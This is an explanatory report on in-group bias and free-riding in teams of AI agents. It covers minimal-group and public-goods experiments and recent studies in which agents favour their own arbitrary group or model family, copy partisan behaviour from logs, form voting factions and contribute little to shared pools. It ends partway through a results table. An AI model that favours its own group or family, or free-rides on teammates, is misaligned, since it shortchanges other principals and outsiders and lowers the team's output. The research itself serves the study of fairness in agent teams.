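# In-group bias and free-riding in teams of AI agents, and what they mean for fairness

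## What are in-group bias, free-riding and fairness in a team of AI agents?

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that works on a task over several steps, using tools or messages. Developers increasingly run agents in groups. Agents that share a task, a resource or a communication channel form a multi-agent system. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation that set it to work, and agents in the same system may have the same principal or different ones.

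In-group bias and free-riding are well-known failings of human groups that have also appeared in groups of AI agents. In-group bias, or in-group favouritism, means treating members of one's own group better than equally deserving outsiders. Free-riding means benefiting from a shared good while contributing less than one's share, because contributing uses up one's own resources. Psychologists and economists were measuring both in people long before language models existed, and researchers have since adapted their tests for agents. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents in arbitrary groups favoured their own group in their awards, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that some models contribute little to a common pool. Either habit can reduce a team's productivity or its fairness, which are separate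 questions.

### How agent teams are built

*Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses. The orchestrator plans the work, assigns pieces of it and combines the results. Each subagent works in its own context window, the text a model can take in at once, then returns its findings and stops. In a code review, one subagent might look for security holes while another checks the tests. If the first finds something that matters to the second, that information has to go through the orchestrator, and details often get lost after several such handoffs.

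Other teams consist of peers. In what Anthropic calls shared state, agents read from and write to a common store, such as a database or a set of files, with no coordinator. A forum or a code repository works in much the same way. Agents can use anything the others post and, if the store records names, see who posted it.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an experimental team feature in which a lead agent works with teammates that message one another directly. Its documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, describes what these agents can find out about each other. A file lists each member's name and ID, plus a role such as "security-reviewer" if the lead assigned one. A shared task list marks each job as pending, in progress or completed. When a message arrives, the software labels it as coming from another Claude session, which reveals the sender's model family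 (the line of models from one developer, such as Claude, GPT, Gemini or Qwen). The documentation mentions no record of how well a member has worked before. Teammates also don't receive the lead's earlier conversation with the user, so they know the team's purpose only from their starting instructions and the project files.

Agents that meet in a market and act for different principals know even less about each other. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol through which agents from different makers can find and message one another. Each agent publishes a card, and Google Cloud lists a name, a description, a provider and a set of skills among its fields. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, describes the provider as optional and does not list model family or past performance among the fields. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes it a principle that agents work from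 declared capabilities and need not share their internal thoughts or plans. The card is also a self-description, so whoever writes it has reason to make it attractive. A market operator could add ratings to show how agents have performed in the past.

An agent can favour others only on the basis of information it has about them, so it cannot deliberately prefer its own model family if it has no clue which family a stranger belongs to. A team that records only a list of finished jobs, without names, will also have trouble finding a member who did none of them.

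### The minimal group experiments

Favouritism is hard to isolate in ordinary life because real groups have old quarrels and conflicting interests. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel and his colleagues set out to remove both. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes their method. Boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots they had seen on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The experimenters then told each boy privately which group he was in. They said the groups were based on the boys' answers, but they had assigned them at random.

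Next, each boy divided money between pairs of other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups, such as member 51 of group X and member 33 of group Y. The boys favored their own groups even though they had nothing to gain by it, since they could not award money to themselves and never dealt with the recipients. *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination*, published in Scientific American in 1970, presented the first results and suggested that merely dividing people into groups is enough to trigger discrimination. The 1971 experiments supported this.

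The usual measure of favouritism in such a test is a subtraction:

favouritism = points to the in-group candidate − points to the out-group candidate

Suppose one option gives 15 points to the in-group member and 14 to the outsider, while another gives 11 and 5. Favouritism, measured as the in-group member's lead, is 1 point in the first option and 6 in the second. Someone who only wanted the in-group to get as many points as possible would choose the first. Yet Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, report that people tended to give up absolute gains for a bigger lead over the other group. Fairness also influenced their choices, so they typically compromised and stopped well short of taking everything for their own group.

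A score of zero shows impartial treatment only if the two candidates deserve the same award. If one is better, the difference reflects both merit and favouritism, so an experimenter has to show the same candidate under both labels to isolate the favouritism. The score also doesn't show the level of the awards, since 11 and 5 give the same score, 6, as 15 and 9.

Critics objected early on that the boys were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted, since the booklets mentioned hardly anything except groups. Tajfel and Turner answer that few participants guessed the hypothesis when asked afterwards, and that those who did guess it did not always act on it. Their better argument is that even if a hint from an experimenter is enough, that doesn't explain why the hint so reliably produces rivalry, when participants could as easily have split the money fairly or worked together to get as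 much of it as possible. This reply works reasonably well for schoolboys, but it is weaker for language models, whose training text almost certainly includes accounts of these experiments.

A boy might also have favoured fellow admirers of Klee because they shared his taste. Billig and Tajfel ruled this out in 1973 by telling participants that the groups were random and finding that the favouritism persisted. Tajfel and Turner argue that people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, and so want those groups to compare well with others. It is far from clear whether anything similar applies to a language model.

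The original samples were small and narrow. Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments* reports 64 boys from a single school in Bristol for the first experiment, and Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* reports 48 for the experiment with the paintings. In *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025) tested 1,850 people and found favouritism in every country, though its strength varied widely. Across the sample, the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times higher when the other person belonged to the chooser's own group. Their groups were not strictly minimal, because participants first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus, and that may have inflated the figure. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues note that wording that reminds people of loyalty or competition strengthens the effect, and that wording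 that emphasises equality weakens it.

### The public goods game

Economists study free-riding with a different test. In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment of tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool and splits it equally among all the players, including any who paid nothing. Each player's payoff is:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier ÷ number of players) × total contributions

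The multiplier must be greater than 1, or pooling would create nothing, and smaller than the number of players, or agents would have no temptation to hold back. Suppose four agents have 10 tokens each and the multiplier is 1.6, the value that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use. Each token in the pool becomes 1.6 tokens, and each agent receives a quarter of that, 0.4. An agent that contributes a token therefore loses 0.6, while the other three gain 1.2 between them.

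| Who pays in 10 tokens | Payoff to each contributor | Payoff to each non-contributor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 16 | – | 64 |
| Three | 12 | 22 | 58 |
| Two | 8 | 18 | 52 |
| One | 4 | 14 | 46 |
| None | – | 10 | 40 |

An agent that keeps its 10 tokens ends up 6 better off than if it had contributed them, whatever the others do. It gets 22 instead of 16 if the other three contribute, and 10 instead of 4 if none of them do.

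A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The bottom row is the only one in this game. Every agent there would prefer the top row, but none can reach it alone, and the first to switch lowers its own payoff from 10 to 4.

A Pareto optimum is an outcome in which nobody can become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. The bottom row is not one, since all four agents would do better with 16. The top row and the second row both are. In the second row, the free-rider can have 22 only if the other three contribute everything they own, so any change that helps one of them leaves the free-rider with less. Full contribution is therefore one of several Pareto optima, although economists often call it the Pareto optimum, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do. It differs from the others in having the largest total, 6 tokens more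 than the second row. If the players could pay each other afterwards, those tokens could leave everyone, including the free-rider, better off than in the second row.

Free-riding is more tempting in a larger team if the multiplier stays the same. With eight agents, each gets back only 0.2 of a token for every token it contributes, so it loses 0.8, compared with 0.6 in the smaller team.

In a working team, the endowment might be an agent's computing budget, and the pool might be a set of tests or checked facts that everyone relies on. The comparison is loose, because no one tells a coding agent what its share of a good test suite is worth, and the agent may gain nothing by leaving its budget unspent.

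### Free-riding, withholding and loafing

Research on teams often treats free-riding and social loafing as the same thing. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (López de Aberasturi Gómez, Sierra and Sabater-Mira, 2024) does so in modelling teamwork as a public goods game, and the review *Making better decisions in groups* uses the terms as synonyms. For AI agents, it helps to distinguish the two because they have different causes and probably need different remedies.

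Free-riding is possible only when an agent keeps something by not contributing. Withholding means failing to give help or information even though the agent would lose nothing by giving it, so self-interest cannot explain it, at least within the rules of the game. Loafing means putting less effort into a task because others are, or seem to be, working on it too.

An experimenter can tell free-riding, withholding and loafing apart by changing one condition at a time. If agents contribute less when they have to give up more to do so, they are free-riding. If an agent understands the task but still holds back when it would give up nothing by helping, it is withholding. To test for loafing, the experimenter keeps what the agent gives up and its rewards the same, tells it that five others are on the same job, and checks whether it does less.

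That last design resembles earlier experiments on people. In 1913 the French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann published measurements of people pulling on a rope, which showed that the force per person fell as the group grew. Bad timing could have explained this. Schimmel and Daniel's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* describes a 1974 experiment in which Ingham and colleagues blindfolded participants and let some of them believe they were pulling with a team that did not exist. These participants still pulled less hard, which bad timing could not explain because they were pulling alone. More recently, *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* found that individual effort in the largest groups was roughly 30% below that of people working alone. Loafing is far from universal, though, and people do much less of it when others can identify and judge their contribution.

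Some shortfalls in a team's work have more ordinary causes than free-riding or bias. Anthropic warns that Claude Code teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed or stop after an error. On the task list, both look like shirking. If an orchestrator cuts too much from a subagent's report, the subagent can also seem to have withheld something.

### Efficiency and fairness

Efficiency concerns how much a team produces and at what cost. Fairness concerns how the benefits and burdens fall on agents, principals and outsiders.

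According to *multi agent research system*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests with its 2025 models, a lead agent with subagents scored 90.2% better on research tasks than a single agent. Such teams used about 15 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and that developers pay for) as an ordinary chat, while a single agent used about 4 times as many. The team therefore cost nearly four times as much as a single agent for a score not quite twice as high, which is worthwhile only if the answer is valuable enough.

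A team can be fair but inefficient. When nobody contributes to the pool, each agent ends up with 10 tokens, an equal split, but together they have 24 fewer than they could have had. With favouritism, a team can be efficient but unfair. If an orchestrator always hires an outside agent from its own model family over an equally good one from another family at the same price, the work is done just as well, but the other agent's principal never gets any business.

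Free-riding usually lowers the team's total payoff and makes the split less even, but who it harms depends on the agents' principals. If all four agents in the game belong to one company, a single free-rider reduces that company's total from 64 tokens to 58, and the uneven split doesn't matter to the company. If they belong to four customers, three of them lose 4 tokens each and the fourth gains 6 at their expense.

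Fairness can also mean rewarding members for what they contribute instead of giving them equal shares. López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues mention the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member with the amount it adds to the total, averaged over every order in which the team could have assembled. Under this rule, if three agents each contribute 10 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing, the contributors would receive 16 each from the pool and the free-rider would keep only its own 10, so agents would do better by contributing. But the rule requires knowing who contributed what, and in many agent teams nobody knows. When applied to the team alone, it also gives nothing to an equally able outsider whom the team never let in.

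## Do agents favour an arbitrary group, and what drives it?

Most models that researchers have tested favour an arbitrary group when they can see who belongs to it and lose nothing by favouring its members. When agents have to give up something of their own, the group's name has much less effect, and what they have seen group members do for each other matters more. A few recent models treat everyone alike until they see others take sides.

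### Favouritism when kindness is free

The broadest evidence comes from language models that were only completing sentences. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models, each of which wrote 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. Among the 56 models that could continue the bare phrase, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are". Only four of the 56 showed no preference for "we", and six showed no hostility to "they".

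Models probably pick up this bias from their training text. Hu and colleagues made the same comparison on web pages of the kind that developers use for training, and found that the odds of a positive sentence were 68% higher for "we" and the odds of a negative one were 70% higher for "they". They then trained some older models further on Twitter posts by US Republicans and Democrats. In those models, the two figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. When the researchers removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts before training, the small model GPT-2 ended up about as biased as it had been at the start, or less so.

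This is quite different from favouring an arbitrary group, because nobody told the models who "we" were. A web page that begins "We are" often belongs to a company advertising itself, which would make the sentence positive even without any group loyalty. The bias was also weaker in models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers use as agents.

In *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents*, Lee (2026) tested whether group names affect how agents treat each other. Each simulation had 20 agents, ten given the meaningless label Kappa and ten the equally meaningless Tilon. On each of 500 turns, the software paired an agent with a random partner, and the agent chose to compliment, cooperate with, offer an alliance to or criticise the partner, gossip about someone else, or stay neutral. Fixed rules turned these choices into trust scores between 0 and 1. All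 scores began at 0.5, a compliment added 0.15 and a criticism subtracted 0.15. Lee used six fairly small open models from different developers and ran each 20 times under each of three conditions.

When agents could not see the group labels, their average trust in the two groups differed by less than 0.008 with every model. When the labels were visible, agents trusted insiders more than outsiders, by between 0.014 (OLMo) and 0.100 (Qwen3). Qwen3 agents were 15.8 percentage points more likely to cooperate with an insider than with an outsider, 14.6 points more likely to pay a compliment, and 30.1 points less likely to stay neutral. Neither criticism nor gossip became more common with any model once the labels were visible. An auditor who only counted criticisms and compliments would therefore have missed the bias, which was in who received the compliments.

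Agents showed bias even when they saw few group labels. In the main experiment, labels appeared beside every name in an agent's list of trust scores, so it could see them up to 21 times in a single turn. When Lee cut the labels to two, the agent's own and its partner's, between 34% and 80% of the bias remained, depending on the model. Agents also mentioned the groups when explaining their choices, in 6.9% to 30.5% of cases with visible labels, compared with at most about 1% without them.

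The size of the trust gap is a poor guide to real deployments because it depends on the simulation's rules. A friendly act raised trust on both sides, and agents saw their trust scores on every turn, so early favours encouraged later ones. The gap was still growing when the simulations stopped. This feedback between favours and trust scores also makes it hard to tell what the agents were responding to. An agent that complimented an insider on turn 400 might have been reacting to the label, to a trust score raised by earlier favours, or to both.

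Agents also gave up nothing by giving a compliment. In a third condition, Lee let agents cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of their own turns, expecting scarcity to sharpen the rivalry between the groups. Instead, the average bias was lower than before with all six models, although the limit also left agents with fewer favours to hand out unevenly.

Lee's *Toward a Social Psychology of AI* (2026) later used a design closer to Tajfel's. According to Chen's *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), agents in arbitrary groups favoured their own group when they divided points once, at no loss to themselves. Members of a minority did so more strongly.

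In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) looked for signs that gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was only repeating what it had read about such experiments. Prompts either named the psychological study or presented the same task as routine. The groups were either the classic ones, admirers of Klee and of Kandinsky, or ones with nonsense names and a coin toss. The model often refused to take part, with the highest rate, 23.8%, when the prompt used the painters and named the study. When the prompt named the study and the model answered, it gave the insider a lead of 21% to 25% of the points with the painters and 13% to 15% with the nonsense names. Bose puts the figure for people at about 35%.

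The smaller lead with unfamiliar groups fits the idea that the model was partly reproducing a known result. This is weak evidence, though, because the coin toss also made it more obvious that the groups meant nothing, and nobody knows how the model would have divided the points in the trials it refused. A different experiment by Bose shows this danger more clearly. The model had to match lines by length after several scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer. It never followed them when the prompt presented this as an ordinary task, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the famous conformity experiment. Two models from Meta's Llama family hardly followed the majority with either prompt.

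Favouritism can also affect which answers an agent believes. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, told each agent to play a person with a given background, and then created peers with similar or dissimilar backgrounds. The agent first answered a question alone. It then heard from one peer of each kind and gave a final answer. To measure the bias, the researchers took the agents that had been right at first and calculated:

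tribe coefficient = share adopting the similar peer's wrong answer − share adopting the dissimilar peer's wrong answer

The coefficient was positive for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, and it rose as the difference in similarity between the two peers grew. The coefficient fell to nearly zero when the researchers removed the descriptions of the peers but kept their answers. Agents were also more willing to accept a correct answer from a similar peer. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored correct answers from dissimilar ones.

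These groups were not arbitrary, and the agents were playing parts. A model playing a retired farmer may side with another farmer because that fits the role. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) avoided this problem by telling a model only that it belonged to Group Blue, then showing it seven participants who all gave the same wrong answer. They tested 12 open models on nine sets of questions. With no groups mentioned, the models switched from their own answer to the majority's 13.3% of the time. This rose to 16.4% when the majority was from Group Blue and fell to 4.2% when it was from Group Green.

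So the colours made the models a little more trusting of insiders and much less trusting of outsiders. The distrust helped in this experiment because the majority was always wrong. But the models had not checked the answers any more carefully, so they would probably also distrust outsiders who were right. Consistent with this, when Soffer and colleagues added a single outsider who gave the correct answer, models followed their own group's wrong majority 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% without the outsider. These figures are averages across arbitrary groups and two other kinds of group.

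Most of the effect disappeared when the models reasoned step by step before answering. They then followed a Blue majority 8.0% of the time and a Green majority 4.8% of the time, so the gap shrank from about 12 percentage points to about 3. The bias is probably a bigger concern for a team that uses cheap models without such reasoning.

### Favouritism when giving has a cost

Chen noticed that in all the published minimal group studies of language models, agents handed out points that they could not keep. Like Tajfel's schoolboys, they gave up nothing by favouring their own group. Chen therefore tested fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models on two versions of the same experiment, only one of which required agents to give something up to favour their group.

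Each society had eight agents, known only as A1 to A8, in two groups with names such as Blue and Gold. The software reshuffled the names for every society. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between two others, one from each group, and a log recorded who had given what to whom and which group they belonged to. By the end, each agent had about 30 entries to look back on. It then made a series of decisions, each with no memory of the earlier ones. Chen varied one thing at a time, such as whether the agent could see the log or the group names.

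In the free task, the agent splits ten points between an insider and an outsider, and the prompt says that it receives nothing either way. The costly task adds the option of keeping some or all of the points. In both, favouritism is again the insider's lead, which can be anything from −10 to 10. Two subtractions separate the influence of the group's name from the influence of shared experience:

label effect = favouritism with names but no log − favouritism with neither

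history effect = favouritism with names and log − favouritism with names but no log

GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, relied much less on the group label when it could keep the points for itself. Its label effect fell from 9.57 points in the free task to 2.25, while its history effect rose from 0.43 to 7.75. In the free task, the group name alone was enough for an insider to get almost all the points.

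| Model | Label effect, free | Label effect, costly | History effect, free | History effect, costly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.24 | 4.36 | 0.76 | 5.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| o3 | 4.46 | 1.27 | 5.29 | 7.21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.62 | 2.73 | 1.91 | 4.45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
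| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

Most of the other OpenAI models changed in the same way. Twelve of the fifteen had a label effect of more than 3 points in the free task. The effect was smaller in the costly task for all twelve, with the median falling from about 6 points to about 2. The history effect in the costly task was between about 3.5 and 8 points for eleven of the fifteen.

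Terra's two effects add up to 10 in both tasks. If it splits points evenly when it has neither names nor a log, then with both it gives the insider all ten points, even when it could have kept them. Being able to keep the points did not make Terra fairer towards outsiders once it had a history with its group. It only changed how much favouritism the name produced by itself. The sums for several other models, such as GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, are also nearly the same in both tasks.

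This also means the low history effects in the free task are misleading. Terra was already within half a point of the maximum before it saw the log, so the log could add at most half a point. Chen calls this a ceiling effect.

The costly task has a similar problem at the other end. Without a log, agents kept between 3.4 and 8.7 of their ten points. An agent that keeps six has only four to give, so its measured favouritism cannot exceed four, however biased it is. With a log, nearly all the models kept less than 3. Part of the history effect is therefore that agents gave more after seeing others give, and gave the extra points to insiders. Reporting the insider's share of the points given away, as well as the lead, would have helped.

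Chen also changed the free prompt one phrase at a time to see why the label had such a strong effect. With the original prompt, between 54% and 58% of answers gave everything to one side. This share fell to 25% when Chen deleted the sentence telling the agent that it would receive nothing either way, and to zero when the agent could keep points. Chen suggests that a free choice between two groups encourages the model to play a group member, which seems plausible because the prompt gives it little else to base a decision on.

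The results depend on wording in other ways too. Chen wrote the prompt in four versions, and the label effect in the free task varied by 3 to 5 points between them. The history effect in the costly task was also unstable on weaker models. On GPT-4.1 mini, a version in plain prose reduced it from 3.77 to −0.10. On nine stronger models it stayed above 2 points in every version, and Chen makes the full claim only for those nine. Each figure comes from at most eight societies, and 15 of the 18 models came from one company, so the broad pattern is more reliable than any particular number.

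### What agents take from a shared history

A history effect could mean that agents become attached to their group over time, as people do, or that they copy the behaviour recorded in the log. Chen ran several tests to find out which.

The history effect grew with the number of rounds in the history, and so did favouritism towards strangers who had the group's label but had never played. Terra showed a history effect of 7.4 points after only two rounds. Some models were still becoming more partisan after ten rounds.

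Agents that had seen the log still favoured insiders after Chen hid the group names, but they could recognise A7 and look up which group A7 had been in. To test whether this explained the bias, Chen gave the same candidates aliases. With the group names still hidden, favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. When the group names were visible, the aliases made almost no difference on 11 of them. Agents can therefore favour their group if they see its name or recognise a member, but nearly all these models showed little or no bias when they could do neither.

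Lee's agents showed practically no bias when the labels were hidden from the start. Lee does describe a bias as invisible to audits, but it occurred with the labels in full view, and only someone counting types of action would miss it. Chen is therefore not quite right to present the alias test as a correction to Lee, as if Lee had found a bias that survives when labels are hidden. The two sets of results are compatible on this point, since agents that never learn who belongs to which group have no way to favour one.

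Chen and Lee do disagree about the cause. Lee thinks the models learned the dynamics of human group identity from their training text and that visible labels trigger these dynamics. Chen thinks agents conform to the behaviour they observe. Lee's simulations cannot settle this, because labels and accumulated trust changed together and agents gave up nothing by acting friendly. Lee's result is probably closer to the label effect in Chen's task where agents also gave up nothing than to the history effect.

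The best evidence for Chen's view comes from replacing the real log with invented ones. Chen wrote several versions, hid the group names when agents decided, and let them keep points for themselves. In one log, each group favoured its own members. In another, everyone split their points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, each group favoured its own, but the insider the agent now had to judge had always been stingy towards it, and the outsider had always been generous.

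| Model | Each group favours its own | Everyone splits evenly | Own group favours outsiders | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.42 | 0.76 | −6.44 | −1.62 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 | −8.85 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 | −7.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.21 | 0.85 | −5.44 | −0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.74 | 0.03 | −5.91 | −4.80 |
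| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 | −4.02 |

With the even log, favouritism was between 0.0 and 1.6 points for every model. When the log showed the agent's own group favouring outsiders, every model favoured outsiders too, and Terra gave them a lead of 9 points. A fixed loyalty to one's own group would not reverse like this, and favouritism copied from studies of minimal groups would not either, because the textbook result is that people favour their own group. The models might still be imitating people, since they could have learned from other studies that people follow norms.

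When the insider was stingy and the outsider generous, the models' preferences differed by ability. Eleven of the OpenAI models favoured the outsider, while the four smallest still favoured the insider. For models in between, seeing the group's name could change the result. When Chen showed it, GPT-4.1 went from favouring the outsider by 1.62 points to favouring the insider by 0.5. This suggests that a good individual record can protect an outsider in a team of agents, provided that the other agents can see it and are capable enough to use it.

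"Conformity" may be too narrow a word for this behaviour. If an agent's own group favours outsiders, the agent has also received less from insiders, so it could be reciprocating their treatment rather than copying it. Chen tried to separate the effect of the agent's own behaviour from that of everyone else's. When the log contained only what others had done, Terra's favouritism was 8.43 points, which could reflect either copying or reciprocity. When the log contained only Terra's own past gifts, it was still 6.33, which can't be reciprocity and looks more like consistency. All three explanations depend on the log, so Chen's case against a fixed identity doesn't depend on which is right.

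An experiment on changing groups suggests that agents don't favour their group only to repay past help. Chen offered agents a free move to another group, and they almost never took it, even when the other group was richer. Most explained that members of their own group had been good to them. Chen then gave them logs in which they had moved anyway, and asked them to divide points between two strangers, one from the old group and one from the new. Agents running on 14 of the 15 models favoured the new group. Gratitude alone would have given them more reason to favour the old one. It seems more likely that they had learned a rule that members of a group look after each other, and applied it to whatever group they were now in.

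The label still plays a larger part than these tests suggest. In the first round of a new society there is no log, so an agent that favours its own group can only be responding to the name. Other agents see this favouritism in the log and copy it, and after ten rounds the record is strongly partisan. History accounts for most of the favouritism by then, but without the label there would probably have been nothing to copy. In most of the experiments after the main comparison, Chen also used the free task for the first ten rounds, when labels have their greatest effect. Agents then had to decide whether to give up their own points after watching a group be generous without giving up any.

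### Models that take sides only when others do

GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during the main comparison, but this was not a firm commitment to impartiality. When Astra saw an invented log in which each group favoured its own, it gave insiders a lead of 5.61 points. It was responding to what others had done, since it gave insiders a lead of almost 5 points after seeing a log of others' behaviour alone, and almost none after seeing a log of only its own. In the live societies, every agent was a copy of Astra and began by sharing equally, so none of them saw any favouritism to copy.

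Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved much like Astra, sharing equally with its own copies but taking sides after reading a partisan log. Claude Opus 5.5 differed from both. When its group favoured outsiders, it did too, giving them a lead of 3.23 points, but when each group in the log had favoured its own, it gave insiders a lead of only 0.83. Chen suggests that a model can have a built-in reluctance to favour its own side. Chen did not test what causes this reluctance, and one model isn't enough to show whether a developer could produce it deliberately.

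Astra's behaviour shows that testing a model only with copies of itself can mislead people choosing a model. A developer who tested Astra this way would conclude that it is impartial. If the developer then put it in a team with models that favour their own group, those models would create a record much like Chen's partisan log. Chen did not report any mixed teams, so we don't know how quickly Astra would start to take sides in one, or whether its equal shares would restrain the other models.

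Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, worked on the question of how bias spreads through a population. In their mathematical model, each agent has opinions and a level of trust in every other agent. Agreement builds trust. A message from a trusted agent pulls the listener's opinion towards it, and a message from a distrusted agent pushes the opinion away. The researchers then gave the agents arbitrary labels and made some of them biased:

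perceived agreement = actual agreement + b, if the speaker has the same label

perceived agreement = actual agreement − b, if the speaker has the other label

Here b is the strength of the bias. If b is large enough, a biased listener treats an outsider's agreement as disagreement, and so trusts the outsider less. The researchers simulated populations of 100 agents, varying b and the number of biased agents.

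Even without bias, the agents split into two hostile camps, but these were unrelated to the labels. With enough bias, the camps matched the labels, so agents with the same label held the same opinions and trusted each other. This splitting of a team along shared labels is called factionalism. With still stronger bias, agents trusted others with their label regardless of their opinions. When b was negative, meaning agents preferred outsiders, they formed a mix of trusting and distrusting relationships, with no stable camps.

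The agents in these populations were sets of equations. To test whether the equations describe language models, Caticha and colleagues measured how one model's opinion and trust changed after it heard from sources of varying reliability. Its opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of 550 measurements, and its trust in 86.0% of 712. This supports the equations as a description of a single conversation, but not necessarily of 100 agents interacting over a long period. Lee's simulations, which used language models throughout, produced less factionalism than one might expect. Visible labels made all six models more biased, but agents that trusted each other tended to share a label in only two of the models, Qwen3 and Falcon. A bias in each agent may therefore be too weak to divide the team, and testing agents one at a time will not show whether it does.

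### Betrayal and repair

If agents follow what their group does, their behaviour should change when the group mistreats them, and when there is a sign that the group disapproves of the mistreatment. Chen tested both. For five rounds, two members of an agent's own group targeted it while the others went along. Afterwards, on 12 of the 15 OpenAI models, the victim gave far less even to members of its group who had taken no part. It usually kept eight or nine of its ten points instead of giving them to the other group.

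Chen then compared the effects of an apology from the culprits, the return of the points, a public reprimand from the rest of the group, and no response. Agents rated how strongly they identified with each group, and on 14 of the 15 models the reprimand restored these ratings most. Terra's favouritism towards insiders, measured in points, followed the same order. Fifteen rounds after the mistreatment ended, it was 2.3 points with no response, 6.1 after an apology, 6.9 after the return of the points and 9.3 after a reprimand. On the stronger models, victims still gave the culprits almost nothing, whatever the response.

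Chen recommends that people who design teams of agents use a public reprimand, as a stronger remedy than making the culprits pay. The reprimand gets a victim to share with its group again. But an agent with a favouritism score of 9.3 gives nearly everything to insiders, so a reprimand that restores sharing within the group leaves outsiders with almost nothing.

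## Do agents favour their own model family?

Some agents favour their own model family, and in teams they mostly respond to the family name they are shown. Mid-sized open models formed voting blocs based on family labels, even when the labels were false. Among stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 shared more with agents labelled as Claude, while most of the others showed no consistent preference. Models that grade written answers also tend to favour their own family, but the text seems to influence them more than the name.

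Model family is the group label an agent is most likely to meet in practice. Developers who mix models from several companies keep track of which is which so they can send a task to the right model or trace an error, and agents can often read the same records. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways agents can learn a model's family: system prompts (the standing instructions an agent receives), agent names and message headers. Developers don't usually expect agents to act on this information.

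### Factions in mixed teams

Del Giudice and colleagues built teams of 9, 12 or 25 agents from up to five families of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. In each round, every agent voted and sent its vote, with a short message, to two teammates of its choice. Agents could read only the messages addressed to them. No agent had a persona, a private goal or a reward of its own.

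The teams played three games. In Leader Election, they had 20 rounds to give one candidate at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, they voted each round on which teammate to remove. Removing an agent required about two thirds of the votes, and the team won once few enough agents remained. The last game used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Agents discussed a question while electing a leader, and the leader's answer counted as the team's.

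The researchers varied only what agents knew about each other. Some teams saw no family names, and some saw the true ones. In others, the researchers shuffled the names so that every agent had a false one, even in its own instructions. They also replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral.

To find out whether a team had split, Del Giudice and colleagues drew a map of who followed whom, which they call an agreement graph. Each link in it has a strength:

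link from A to B = times B's next vote matched the vote A had sent ÷ times A messaged B

If A messaged B in five rounds and B then voted the same way in four of them, the link is 0.8. The researchers compared the average link between agents with the same label to the average between agents with different labels, counting pairs that never made contact as zero. With true labels, the same-label average was 1.7 to 2.5 times the different-label average in Leader Election and 3.0 to 4.7 times in Exclusion.

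A preference for teammates with the same label does not necessarily divide a team, so the researchers also used a standard algorithm to group agents that often agreed with each other. They scored how well these groups matched the labels. A score near 0 means the match is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. The researchers called a team factional only if it passed statistical tests on both the preference and the match.

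| What agents saw, and what the clusters were compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels; real families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 | 0.00–0.05 |
| True labels; real families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.28–0.40 |
| Shuffled labels; labels shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 | 0.17–0.31 |
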